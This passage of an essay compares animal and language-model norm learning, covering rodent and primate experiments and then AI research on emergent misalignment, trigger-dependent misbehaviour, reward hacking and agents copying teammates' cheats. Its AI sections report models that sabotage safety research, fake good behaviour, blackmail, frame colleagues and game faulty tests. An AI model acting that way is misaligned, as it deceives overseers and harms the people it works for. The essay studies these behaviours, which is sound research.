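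Later work has not settled how general the effect is. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describe a version of the experiment by Hess and colleagues in which rats got no food unless they shocked their neighbour. Females gave more shocks than males, whereas the 2020 study found no difference between the sexes. Charron and colleagues think the method is promising but needs more replication.

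### Concern or relief

A rat will often do the same thing whether it wants to help its neighbour or just wants the squealing to stop. In an early experiment described in *Why help others?*, researchers hung a rat in the air, where it screamed, and other rats learned to press a bar that ended its suffering. But rats also learned to press a bar that turned off a recording of screams, even though this helped no other rat.

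If a rat frees a trapped cagemate only to relieve its own distress, leaving should work just as well. A later experiment tested this by trapping a rat's cagemate in a small container in a bright room. The free rat could open the container, and some rats could also escape to a dark room. Those rats took longer to free their cagemates than rats that had to stay. This suggests that relief was part of the motive, although rats like dark places anyway and may have had other reasons to spend time in the dark room.

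A rat might also open a door because it wants company. *Complex Housing, but Not Maternal Deprivation Affects Motivation to Liberate a Trapped Cage-Mate* reports that rats would press a lever to free a cagemate even when they couldn't join it afterwards, so company can't be their only reason. But they worked harder to reach a cagemate that wasn't trapped than to free one that was.

Nobuya Sato and colleagues (2015) put one rat in water, which rats dislike, and gave another rat a door it could open to let the first into a dry area. Rats learned to open the door, and learned faster if they had been in the water themselves. They did not do this for a companion that was dry, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour as a search for company. When they could choose between letting the wet rat out and getting food, they usually let the rat out first.

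This is the most persuasive of the rat experiments, because the rat could have eaten instead of helping. But it may have helped in order to stop a noise that bothered it. *In search of prosociality in rodents* suggests that the alarm calls of trapped rats, which are too high for people to hear, could be a large part of why other rats open the door. Going without food to help shows how much a rat minds the distress, but not whether it minds for the other rat's sake or its own.

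### Punishing a thief who robbed someone else

A rat could care about another rat that had been put in water without disapproving of whoever put it there. To find out whether animals object to what others do, many researchers look for third-party punishment, in which an animal punishes an offender that has not harmed it. A chimpanzee that attacks a thief who took its food may only want the food back, but that would not explain punishing a thief who took another chimpanzee's food.

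In a 2012 experiment, Katrin Riedl and colleagues gave chimpanzees a way to punish another chimpanzee that stole food. Dominant animals retaliated when the thief took their own food, but did not punish the thief for taking another chimpanzee's food, even when the victim was a relative.

The clearest example of third-party punishment in animals is the cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. Cleaners prefer to eat the clients' mucus, which harms the clients. Nichola Raihani and colleagues reported in 2010 that when a female takes mucus from a client, a male cleaner chases her away. He counts as a third party because she has harmed the client and not him. But he also has a stake in the client staying, since a bitten client may leave before he has finished feeding. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* uses the same fish as an example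 of an animal that helps others for selfish reasons. A male could learn to chase females that take mucus simply because he eats better when he does.

The chimpanzees failed a test that a fish passed, although chimpanzees are in most ways more likely to have a moral sense. This suggests that passing the test is weak evidence of a moral sense and failing it is weak evidence against one. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions evidence that even people punish on others' behalf less readily than researchers had supposed, and that the practice varies between cultures. Critics also think that experiments like Riedl's cover too few of the ways animals might punish one another. High-ranking wild chimpanzees break up fights between others, sometimes to their own friends' disadvantage, according to Nautilus' *Animals Feel What's Right and Wrong, Too* (2022). They may do this because they disapprove of the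 fighting, or just because they want a quiet group that they can control.

Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues (2015) looked for disapproval that didn't lead to punishment. They showed captive chimpanzees videos of unfamiliar chimpanzees attacking an infant. The chimpanzees watched these for longer than videos of adults fighting or of a group hunting monkeys, so violence alone can't explain their interest. The researchers suggested that the chimpanzees may have noticed that the attack broke a norm against harming infants. But people also stare at road accidents, and the chimpanzees did not generally become more agitated. Looking longer shows that they found the attack unusual or important, but it isn't good evidence that they had the sense of appropriateness that Andrews describes, let alone that they thought the attack was wrong.

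### Unequal pay

The best-known evidence that animals object to how others behave comes from experiments on unequal rewards. In 2003 Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal had capuchin monkeys do a simple task for a piece of cucumber. Monkeys that saw their partner get a grape for the same task became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Researchers later reported similar protests in chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs.

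Friederike Range and colleagues asked pairs of dogs in Vienna to give a paw. A dog that got nothing while its partner got food stopped giving its paw sooner than dogs that were tested alone and got nothing, so it wasn't reacting only to the lack of food. But dogs didn't seem to mind if both got food and the partner's was better, so if they have a sense of fairness, it is a rough one.

Jan Engelmann and colleagues proposed in 2017 that the animals protest because they are disappointed in the experimenter. On this view, a monkey that can see grapes expects the person handing out food to give it one, and protests when she doesn't, whatever its partner gets. Such a monkey would have expectations about how others should treat it, but no idea that equal work deserves equal reward.

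The dispute continues. In 2024, Oded Ritov and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found no evidence that animals object to receiving less than a partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia, however, cites 2025 work by Radovanović and colleagues as evidence that animals do object, and as a challenge to the disappointment explanation.

James Hutton, the philosopher who wrote the Nautilus article, puts more weight on a result that disappointment explains less well. In 2010 Brosnan and colleagues found that some chimpanzees refused grapes when their partners were getting only carrots. De Waal had doubted that animals judge acts that don't affect them, and Hutton replies that people also notice unfairness much more readily when they are the ones treated unfairly. That is true, but people can be brought to see that they have treated someone else unfairly. A chimpanzee that refuses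 a grape might have recognised that its partner was being treated unfairly, or it might have been nervous about eating in front of a partner who was getting upset.

### Norms that nobody needs to understand

One difficulty with all these experiments is that they look for a norm and an understanding of it at the same time. Evan Westra and colleagues propose separating the two. In their view, a social norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group keep up because others reward them for conforming or punish them for not conforming. Queuing is a norm in this sense because people glare at anyone who pushes in, whereas running for shelter from the rain is not, because people do it to stay dry.

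With this definition, researchers can look for norms by observing how others react, without first deciding what animals think. In one experiment, researchers taught some groups of vervet monkeys to prefer blue maize and others to prefer pink. Monkeys that moved to a group with the opposite preference switched to its colour, although both colours were available. This was a norm if they switched because the residents treated conformists better, but only a sensible way to learn if they assumed that the residents knew which food was good.

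On this account, rewards for conforming matter as much as punishment. A group might welcome newcomers who behave as its members do, or a mother might nudge her young towards the usual behaviour. So the absence of third-party punishment in Riedl's experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees have no norms.

Critics object that the definition is too broad. Mormon crickets march in huge swarms and eat any cricket that stops. This threat keeps the swarm moving, so by this definition marching is a social norm, which sounds absurd. Westra and colleagues accept this conclusion. They say that many different psychological processes can sustain norms, some very simple, and that what a group does is a separate question from what its members understand.

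This is a reasonable way to define a norm, but finding one in a group of animals is little evidence that they can tell right from wrong. The crickets behind eat the ones in front out of hunger, not disapproval. Sellars's trainees follow patterns without grasping the rule, but their trainers do grasp it, whereas no cricket in the swarm has to. To show that an animal thinks an act is wrong, researchers would have to find out why it objects, and not only that its objections make others conform.

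### An experiment that could tell these learners apart

Suppose a rat can press one lever for one pellet or another for two, but the second lever also drops a neighbouring rat into cold water. The first rat can at any time close a shutter that blocks the sight, sound and smell of its neighbour. It has already watched other rats use the levers with the shutter closed, from where it could see that the neighbour still got wet.

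In the last stage, the rat watches a stranger soak the neighbour to get an extra pellet. The neighbour is then taken away, dry and safe. The rat can now give up one of its own pellets to stop the stranger's food, which won't help the neighbour or bring any benefit to itself. What it does should depend on what it has learned:

| What matters to the rat | Neighbour in view | Shutter available | After the stranger's act |
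|---|---|---|---|
| Its own food and penalties | Takes two pellets | Takes two pellets | Keeps its pellet |
| Not seeing or hearing distress | Takes one | Closes the shutter and takes two | Keeps its pellet |
| How the neighbour fares | Takes one | Takes one | Keeps its pellet |
| That nobody should soak the neighbour for food | Takes one | Takes one | May pay to stop the stranger's food |

Nearly everything dogs and rats have learned from punishment fits the first row, and so does the cleaner fish's chasing. The rats that spared their neighbours belong in at least the second row. Concern for a neighbour would be needed to explain a rat's behaviour only if the rat kept taking one pellet when it could close the shutter. Rowlands could then say that the rat was acting for a moral reason. It is doubtful that most rats would pass this test, because rats were slower to help when they could leave.

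A rat might also take one pellet out of habit, because it had come to dislike the second lever. To check this, the researchers could show the rat that its neighbour now had a dry platform to land on. A rat that had been thinking of its neighbour should soon go back to taking two pellets, whereas a rat avoiding the lever from habit would have no reason to try it again.

The last stage needs controls too, because the rat might just fear the stranger or link it with squealing. In one comparison, a fault in the machine would soak the neighbour just as often while the stranger ate. In another, the stranger would get the neighbour wet while pulling it out of a worse trap. A rat that objected to the harm itself should give something up to stop the original stranger's food, but not to stop the food of the strangers in these two comparisons. If the rat did nothing, this would prove little, since many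 people think an act is wrong but do nothing to punish it.

Even a rat that passed might only be enforcing a local custom. Psychologists ask children whether hitting would be all right if the school allowed it. Researchers could put a similar question to animals by moving them, as the vervets moved, into a group that prefers a different food and routinely soaks its neighbours for pellets. An animal that adopted the group's taste in food, but still refused to soak anyone and still gave something up to stop those who did, would be treating the two rules much as a three-year-old does. The rewards it had received would not easily explain this. Researchers might be able to run some of these tests without making any animal suffer, by using robots as the victims, but they would first have to find out whether rats take the robots for real rats.

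## What language models learn when they are rewarded and penalised

Unlike a rat, a language model can explain why it refused to do something, but the explanation by itself is weak evidence that the model learned the act was wrong, because it has learned from many explanations that people wrote. Researchers can instead train two copies of a model on the same acts, change only what the acts mean, and compare how the copies behave afterwards. If training taught a model only which acts to perform, the copies should behave alike.

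### The same code for two purposes

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate an assistant that supplies computer code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to programming, the models also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Other copies learned from the same flawed code, but in their examples the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class about security. In Betley's tests these copies did not turn malicious.

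Both groups had learned to write the same code, so the request must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing flawed code, and that its behaviour looks malicious without the request.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, retested the copies trained on the teaching examples and found that some were more harmful than they had seemed. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful or deceptive when the same questions were worded like the teaching requests. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

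In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model then gave bad answers to 8.7% of messages from someone bored on a fishing trip, and to none from someone bored on a road trip. A person who had come to think that poisoning people was acceptable, or wrong, would not change their mind because a message mentioned fishing. The researchers also attached an instruction to bad examples to explain the behaviour away. The same instruction could later bring the behaviour back, and in some copies of the model so could an instruction that meant the opposite. These models were responding partly to how closely the wording resembled their training rather than to what it meant.

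### Cheating with and without permission

Betley's models learned by imitation. A model that learns reward hacking is more like a dog that gets a biscuit, because it tries things and the reward strengthens whatever works. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models rewarded for cheating on coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research, fake good behaviour and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but mostly didn't develop the other misconduct.

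Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this with an open model, Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat, and by the end of training it was cheating nearly every time. They scored its general misconduct from 0 to 1, using simulated conversations and two scenarios, one that tempted it to blackmail someone and one that tempted it to frame a colleague. Across five training runs, the models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that had been told cheating was acceptable scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Satvik Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from telling other models that cheating was acceptable.

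The models received the same reward for a successful cheat with or without permission, so the reward can't explain why only those without permission began to behave worse in other ways. The models must have drawn on what they had already learned about cheating. Similarly, a locksmith who practises on locks that their owners have given her doesn't come to think of herself as a burglar, although she learns the same skill.

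Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. This seemed to succeed, as the model described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related questions and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat without the permissive instruction, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than those of models that had never seen the documents. Part of the increase was already present before it learned to cheat, mainly in the blackmail test.

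Jose and Stastny think that documents can easily create a new association but can't easily undo an old one. When documents linked cheating with judging acts by their consequences, models that learned to cheat did reason more in that way as a result. The new documents didn't break the link between cheating and other misconduct, which probably came from the vast amount of text in the model's first training. Whatever the explanation, a model can seem to sincerely hold a moral opinion, and defend it under pressure, while the opinion has little influence on what it learns next.

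### Learning an act or learning a part

A model that has learned to hide security flaws may have learned only what kind of character to play. It first learned to continue text by and about all sorts of people. In that text, someone who secretly puts flaws in a customer's software is likely to be dishonest in other ways too. Training the model to write such code could therefore make it act like a dishonest person in general, whereas writing flawed code at a teacher's request fits a helpful character. Dubiński and colleagues add that a model can learn different characters for different situations, which would explain the fishing trip.

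Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found evidence for this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested the model Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional situation in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model behaved much worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think the model took the situation for the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories often do.

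On this reading, the model still learns more than which acts are rewarded. Flawed code and bad medical advice look nothing alike, but someone who didn't care about harming people might supply either. A model that is trained to produce one and then starts producing the other must have picked up some information about this connection. But knowing which acts belong together is different from thinking that one ought not to do them. A crime novelist has the first kind of knowledge when she works out what her murderer would do next. These models used it to behave worse.

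### Rewards for acts and rewards for reasons

Developers can also reward a model for behaving well. In 2025 Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi did this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate. Each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The model's reward was its earnings in the game plus a moral reward that depended on its moves.

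Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, compared this method with rewarding the model's reasons. A second model read each explanation and scored it from 0 to 4, considering among other things how good the reasoning was and whether it supported the move. In both versions half of the moral score was added to the earnings. Singh then gave the models 30 stories with four possible choices each, and rated the choices from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, selfishness and similar faults, so that lower scores were better. Some tests added instructions that pressed the model to drop its scruples. The models also answered 200 yes-or-no questions about right and wrong. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, did as follows:

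| What the extra training rewarded | Score without pressure | Average rise under pressure | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.048 | 0.162 | 78.0% |
| Earnings only | 0.046 | 0.153 | 77.5% |
| Earnings and moral acts | 0.035 | 0.032 | 66.5% |
| Earnings and moral reasons | 0.032 | 0.031 | 66.5% |

Rewarding acts and rewarding reasons made this model about equally resistant to pressure. In a larger test with 205 stories, after training that included some pressure, rewarding reasons did slightly better, with a rise of 0.030 compared with 0.045 for rewarding acts. Random rewards had almost no effect, with a rise of 0.168, so practice at facing pressure wasn't enough. That comparison is less conclusive for rewarded acts, because the model already cooperated so reliably that its moves could have earned a moral reward in only 10 of 3,040 attempts, and Singh didn't test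 whether other rare rewards would have worked as well.

The last column fits less well with the idea that the models had learned more about right and wrong. Both kinds of moral training led to 23 more mistakes in 200 questions. A person who gave in to temptation less often but became worse at telling which acts were wrong would have gained firmness rather than understanding. The firmness was also limited, because even after training that rewarded reasons, the model's score rose from 0.045 to 0.167 when it was instructed to play a ruthless character from a famous story.

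Rewarding a model for its reasons also encourages it to give whatever reasons the judge scores highly. The judge's scores for the smallest model hardly varied, so they gave it no guidance about how to act, and Singh thinks it learned to talk ethically without behaving any better. A larger model might learn to mention ethical theories by name because doing so raises its score. Nobody had checked the judge's scores against people's moral judgments. A model can therefore come to weigh a penalty for bad reasoning against other rewards, as the sales program did with its penalty for lying.

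### Training that explains why

Anthropic has tried to give its models reasons as well as rewards. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Claude's earlier constitution focused on explicit principles. In the new one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally favour good judgment over strict rules and try to explain the rules they keep, hoping Claude will understand the reasons and agree with them.

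Askell and colleagues think that a rule without an explanation can teach a model the wrong lesson. Suppose that developers train a model always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this doesn't help the person. The model might conclude that it is the kind of thing that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and then act that way in other situations. Like Nichols's learner, it would have to work out how widely the rule applies, but it would also be working out what sort of character would follow the rule.

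Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training examples work better when they explain why an act is wrong. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. In a second set of examples, the assistant also resisted but more often discussed its values and why the act would be wrong. Training on these lowered the rate to about 3%.

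The assistant behaved well in both sets, so good behaviour alone doesn't account for the improvement. The researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced a moral dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The model's own misconduct fell to about 1%, although none of these examples showed an AI resisting temptation. Training on examples of resisting temptation took about 28 times as much text to achieve the same result. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution.

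Hampton thought that people could learn more than animals from an electric fence because they could ask why it was there. When a model gives others good reasons not to blackmail anyone and then refrains from blackmail itself, its behaviour looks like learning from those reasons. Training on the dilemmas alone was more like the way an animal learns from the fence. It reduced blackmail by a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to nearly zero, but that model still misbehaved far more often than its successors in situations unlike those in its training.

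The advice might instead have taught the model to play a more thoughtful character. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They deliberately included the characters' reasons in the stories, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind AIs might have worked. The models also gave somewhat different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they may have learned to describe Claude's beliefs without fully sharing them.

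Reasons and character are compatible explanations here, since part of having a good character is being moved by good reasons. But it is unclear whether the reasons have any effect of their own. Researchers could test this by writing two sets of advice with the same thoughtful tone and the same conclusions, one giving sound reasons and the other irrelevant ones. If both worked equally well, the model would have learned the tone rather than the reasons.

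### When a teammate gets away with cheating

A model's good conduct may also depend on what it sees others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, each a language model working on a programming problem. Each problem had one faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An agent could instead report the fault, or submit honest code and fail the test.

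When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The agents had not been retrained, and the rule still applied. Telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68, even without a teammate to copy.

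Rejecting a cheat did surprisingly little to stop other agents from cheating. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68% of agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied cheats much more often when these were labelled "accepted". A cheat may also show agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats too. Both explanations are probably right.

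The agents treated the ban on cheating like a convention. If they had thought of cheating as three-year-olds think of hitting, as wrong even when someone permits it, the label should have made little difference. Fooling a faulty test doesn't obviously hurt anyone, and the agents may have inferred from the acceptance that whoever set the task didn't mind, much as parents in Haifa may have inferred from the fine that they could pay to be late. The agents might not treat a ban on poisoning people the same way.

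Agents also responded to criticism. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so when an honest teammate posted a warning, and 2 when there were two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, most agents cheated despite a warning. Models also differed, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks training may partly explain these differences, but tested only one Anthropic model.

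### Competence and the imitation of moral talk

In 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing whether language models have moral competence. On their account, a model's moral performance is good if its answers are acceptable, but it has moral competence only if it gives those answers because of the considerations that make them right. "You can perform well but not understand," the philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service in Alabama.

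A model that appears to reason about a moral dilemma may instead be reproducing what people have written about similar ones, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Standard moral tests can't distinguish the two because the training text includes the tests and discussions of them. They therefore recommend testing models on new cases that people are unlikely to have discussed, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

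Testers should also change the details of a case and see which changes affect the answer. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects her surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when the party is mentioned. It should not change its answer because the lie was told on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Some models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) applies this idea to an earlier stage of moral thinking by testing whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter.

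Tests of this kind have found imitation in earlier models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reviews studies in which models scored well on a standard test of moral reasoning, then did much worse when researchers changed the language or the wording. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), models have also adjusted their moral justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. Like a lawyer's speech in court, justifications adjusted in this way are not evidence of belief.

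Consistency isn't enough, because a model could be consistently wrong or consistently repeat one school of thought. The roadmap raises the related problem that moral standards vary between cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model can produce answers from several incompatible moral outlooks without having a stable one of its own. A good teacher of ethics can also answer from several outlooks, but she can say which one she accepts and is expected to live by it.

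In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) test more than a model's verdicts. They test whether it can find the morally relevant features of a case without having them pointed out, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgment, and notice when it needs more information. The last of these seems particularly useful to test, because a model that had only learned which words go with condemnation would have no reason to ask, for example, whether a man carrying a crying child out of a shop was her father.

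May doesn't think current AI systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. His view is a reasonable warning against trusting fluent advice. But if the right tests don't yet exist, as he says, the lack of tests isn't evidence that the models would fail them.

### Whether models separate harm from bad manners

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, searched the internals of 14 open models for something like the moral/conventional distinction. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by a few words. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of the evidence for a claim. Five people who didn't know what the study was about rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227 pairs.

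A language model contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To find which heads mattered for moral verdicts, the researchers copied a head's output from one phrase of a pair into the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed. The same heads mattered about as much for verdicts on rudeness and imprudence. The ratio of their share of the effect on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. The models thus seem to use largely the same heads to judge theft, bad manners and risky shortcuts.

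The models could nevertheless tell the standards apart. When asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model chose the same standard as the human raters between 81% and 92% of the time. But this information had little influence on the verdicts. In seven of the eight models tested, removing it weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2 to 11%.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Inside the models, six kinds of moral concern, such as harm and unfairness, shared a component that a matched set of non-moral concepts lacked. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the moral concepts had an average similarity of 0.26 and the non-moral ones 0.013. But the non-moral concepts may not have involved norms of any kind, so the shared component could be disapproval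 in general, which is roughly what Liga and colleagues found.

Using the same internal components to judge moral and conventional violations isn't evidence that the models fail to understand morality. Some psychologists think that people also judge cruelty and bad manners with one general capacity. A three-year-old might disapprove of both with the same part of her brain and still think that only the rule about manners depends on the teacher. The important test is whether a model still judges an act wrong when an authority permits it, and neither study included that test. Asking a model would not settle the question, because its training text probably included descriptions of the experiments in which Turiel and others asked children.

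### A test for understanding

A better test would use a case that no existing text describes. Suppose a model runs a warehouse that uses a newly invented packing material. The warehouse has a rule that labels go on the left side of each crate and another that the fans stay off before ten o'clock. The trainers penalise the model equally for breaking either rule and never explain the rules. But the warehouse's documents mention that the fans blow dust from the material into the room where the staff eat breakfast, and that the dust makes them ill.

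The manager then cancels both rules. A model that had learned only about penalties would have no reason to treat the fans differently from the labels. If it put labels wherever was convenient but kept the fans off, or asked the manager about the dust before turning them on, its behaviour would reflect something like the moral/conventional distinction. Next, the warehouse replaces the material with one whose dust is harmless. A model that had understood the problem would now turn the fans on rather than leave them off out of habit. Finally, the warehouse brings back the old material and installs a heater that also blows the dust towards the staff. No rule mentions the heater, and nobody has penalised the model for using it, so leaving it off would be good evidence of moral understanding.

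The model should also be able to explain its decisions, and the explanations should predict what it does. A model that wrote movingly about the health of the staff and then started the fans would have learned only how to talk about the harm. Researchers could also interfere with the model's internal information about the illness, as Liga and colleagues did with information about moral standards. If the model then started the fans while its information about the penalties was intact, the illness would have been part of what was stopping it.

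A model playing a considerate character might pass all of this. So the researchers should repeat the test with different names, roles and wording, and make it look like ordinary work, in case the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the model protected the staff in every version, it would be hard to say how playing the character differed from having it. If it protected them only when it was called Claude, or when the request resembled its training, that would be evidence against understanding. Writing a story about a callous warehouse manager would not be, because the story exposes no real person to the dust.

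Researchers would have to interpret a failure carefully too. A model might start the heater because it failed to predict that the heater would spread the dust, just as a child might eat a berry without knowing it was poisonous. The researchers would first have to ask the model, in a separate conversation, where the dust would go. If it predicted that the staff would fall ill, had another way to keep the warehouse warm, and still started the heater because no rule forbade it, then the penalties had taught it only a rule about fans.
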